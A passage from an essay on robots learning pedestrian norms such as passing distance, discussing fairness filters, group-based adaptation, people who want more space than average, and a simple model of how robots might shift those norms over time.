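Oliveira and colleagues propose filters that would monitor what a system learns and does, and block behaviour that discriminates or breaks the society's laws or principles. For distance, an engineer could check this quite simply by running the robot through the same simulated corridor twice, changing only the apparent race of the pedestrian, and comparing the clearances. But the engineer would need a standard for deciding which differences are unacceptable, and the recordings don't contain one. A system with such a filter no longer just copies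 the norms it observes, which seems right, but somebody has to defend the standard to the people it affects.

### Treating people as samples of a group

Adapting to groups raises a separate objection even when the norm is harmless. A robot that sets its distance by nationality will often be wrong about individuals, because people within a country vary so much. A woman who has lived in Munich all her life may also resent a robot that treats her differently because of her surname, even if it chooses a distance she likes.

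The best reply is that ignoring groups isn't neutral, because a robot needs some default distance and a single model for everybody mostly reflects whoever supplied the most data. A robot in Bonn that used ACME's average would largely follow the habits of people in Singapore and Japan, even if the aim was to treat everyone alike.

Adapting to places instead of people avoids much of this conflict. A robot in Tokyo can keep left for everyone, including tourists, without classifying anybody. For distance, it can start from a local estimate and adjust when a person steps aside or asks for more room. But place can still stand in for ethnicity. If a company learned a separate distance for each neighbourhood, its robots might keep farther from people in a mostly Black neighbourhood. The company should at least check whether wider pavements or lighter crowds explain the difference before building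 it into the robots.

### People who want more room than average

Copying a crowd's average can be unfair even when everyone belongs to the same group. The average does give each person's comfort equal weight, and a robot that always kept the distance the most cautious person wants could block a corridor. But if the Croatian answers follow a bell curve, about one person in six wants at least 138 cm from a stranger, nearly 30 cm more than the average. These people may already have to step aside or wait to keep their distance, and a robot that copied the average would leave them to keep doing so.

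People who find crowds distressing may be missing from recordings of a busy street because they shop early in the morning or take a quieter street. If so, the recordings underestimate how much room local people want, and recording the same street at the same hours for longer won't fix this.

A robot also has less reason than a person to pass close to someone to shorten its path. The detour weight reflects how much people mind walking farther, but a robot doesn't get tired. In the worked example, passing at 1.5 metres instead of 1 would add 30 cm to its path, or about a quarter of a second at walking speed. Where there is space, it could keep the weight people put on closeness but use a much smaller detour weight, and so leave more room than people leave each other. In a narrow or crowded corridor, the extra room would be taken from other pedestrians, so the case for copying the average is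 stronger there.

### Can robots change the norms they learn from?

Norms may change while a robot is learning them, because people adjust to robots and later recordings will include those adjustments. Brown and colleagues filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. They describe how hard it is to plan around people who are changing course because of the robot. They also discuss the "halting problem", in which a machine stops abruptly, the people nearby stop too, and nobody knows who should go first. A study they cite reports that passers-by in Tallinn rescued delivery robots stuck in the snow.

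These are adjustments in the moment. Whether they could accumulate into a new norm depends on what anchors people's behaviour. Suppose a company retrains its robots every year on recordings of pedestrians and adds a safety margin of 10 cm. Suppose also that people's distance from each other shifts a fifth of the way towards the distance the robots keep. If people start each year from a stable preference *p*₀, then:

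next year's distance = 0.8*p*₀ + 0.2 × (this year's distance + 10 cm)

The distance settles at 2.5 cm above *p*₀. But if people have no stable preference and start each year from whatever was normal the year before, this year's distance replaces *p*₀ in the formula. The distance then grows by 2 cm every year without limit, and each new set of recordings seems to show that people like the wider gap.

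Copying can also slow a change already under way. Babbitt and colleagues found that nonverbal behaviour between races had become more equal over time, so a robot trained on old recordings could reproduce the older, less equal behaviour.

Nobody appears to have observed a lasting change of this kind on pavements. Pedestrians in Michigan moved over when a wheelchair kept right, but they were reacting to the wheelchair itself. The result from the onion game is a little closer, because people shared more after a bot had helped them, but they did so only a minute later and within the game.

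Researchers could look for a lasting change by filming how people pass each other on a street before delivery robots arrive and a year afterwards, and doing the same on a similar street without robots. If the gap between people changed only on the first street, the robots would be a likely cause. Filming again some months after the robots had gone would show whether the new distance had become a norm that people kept without them.
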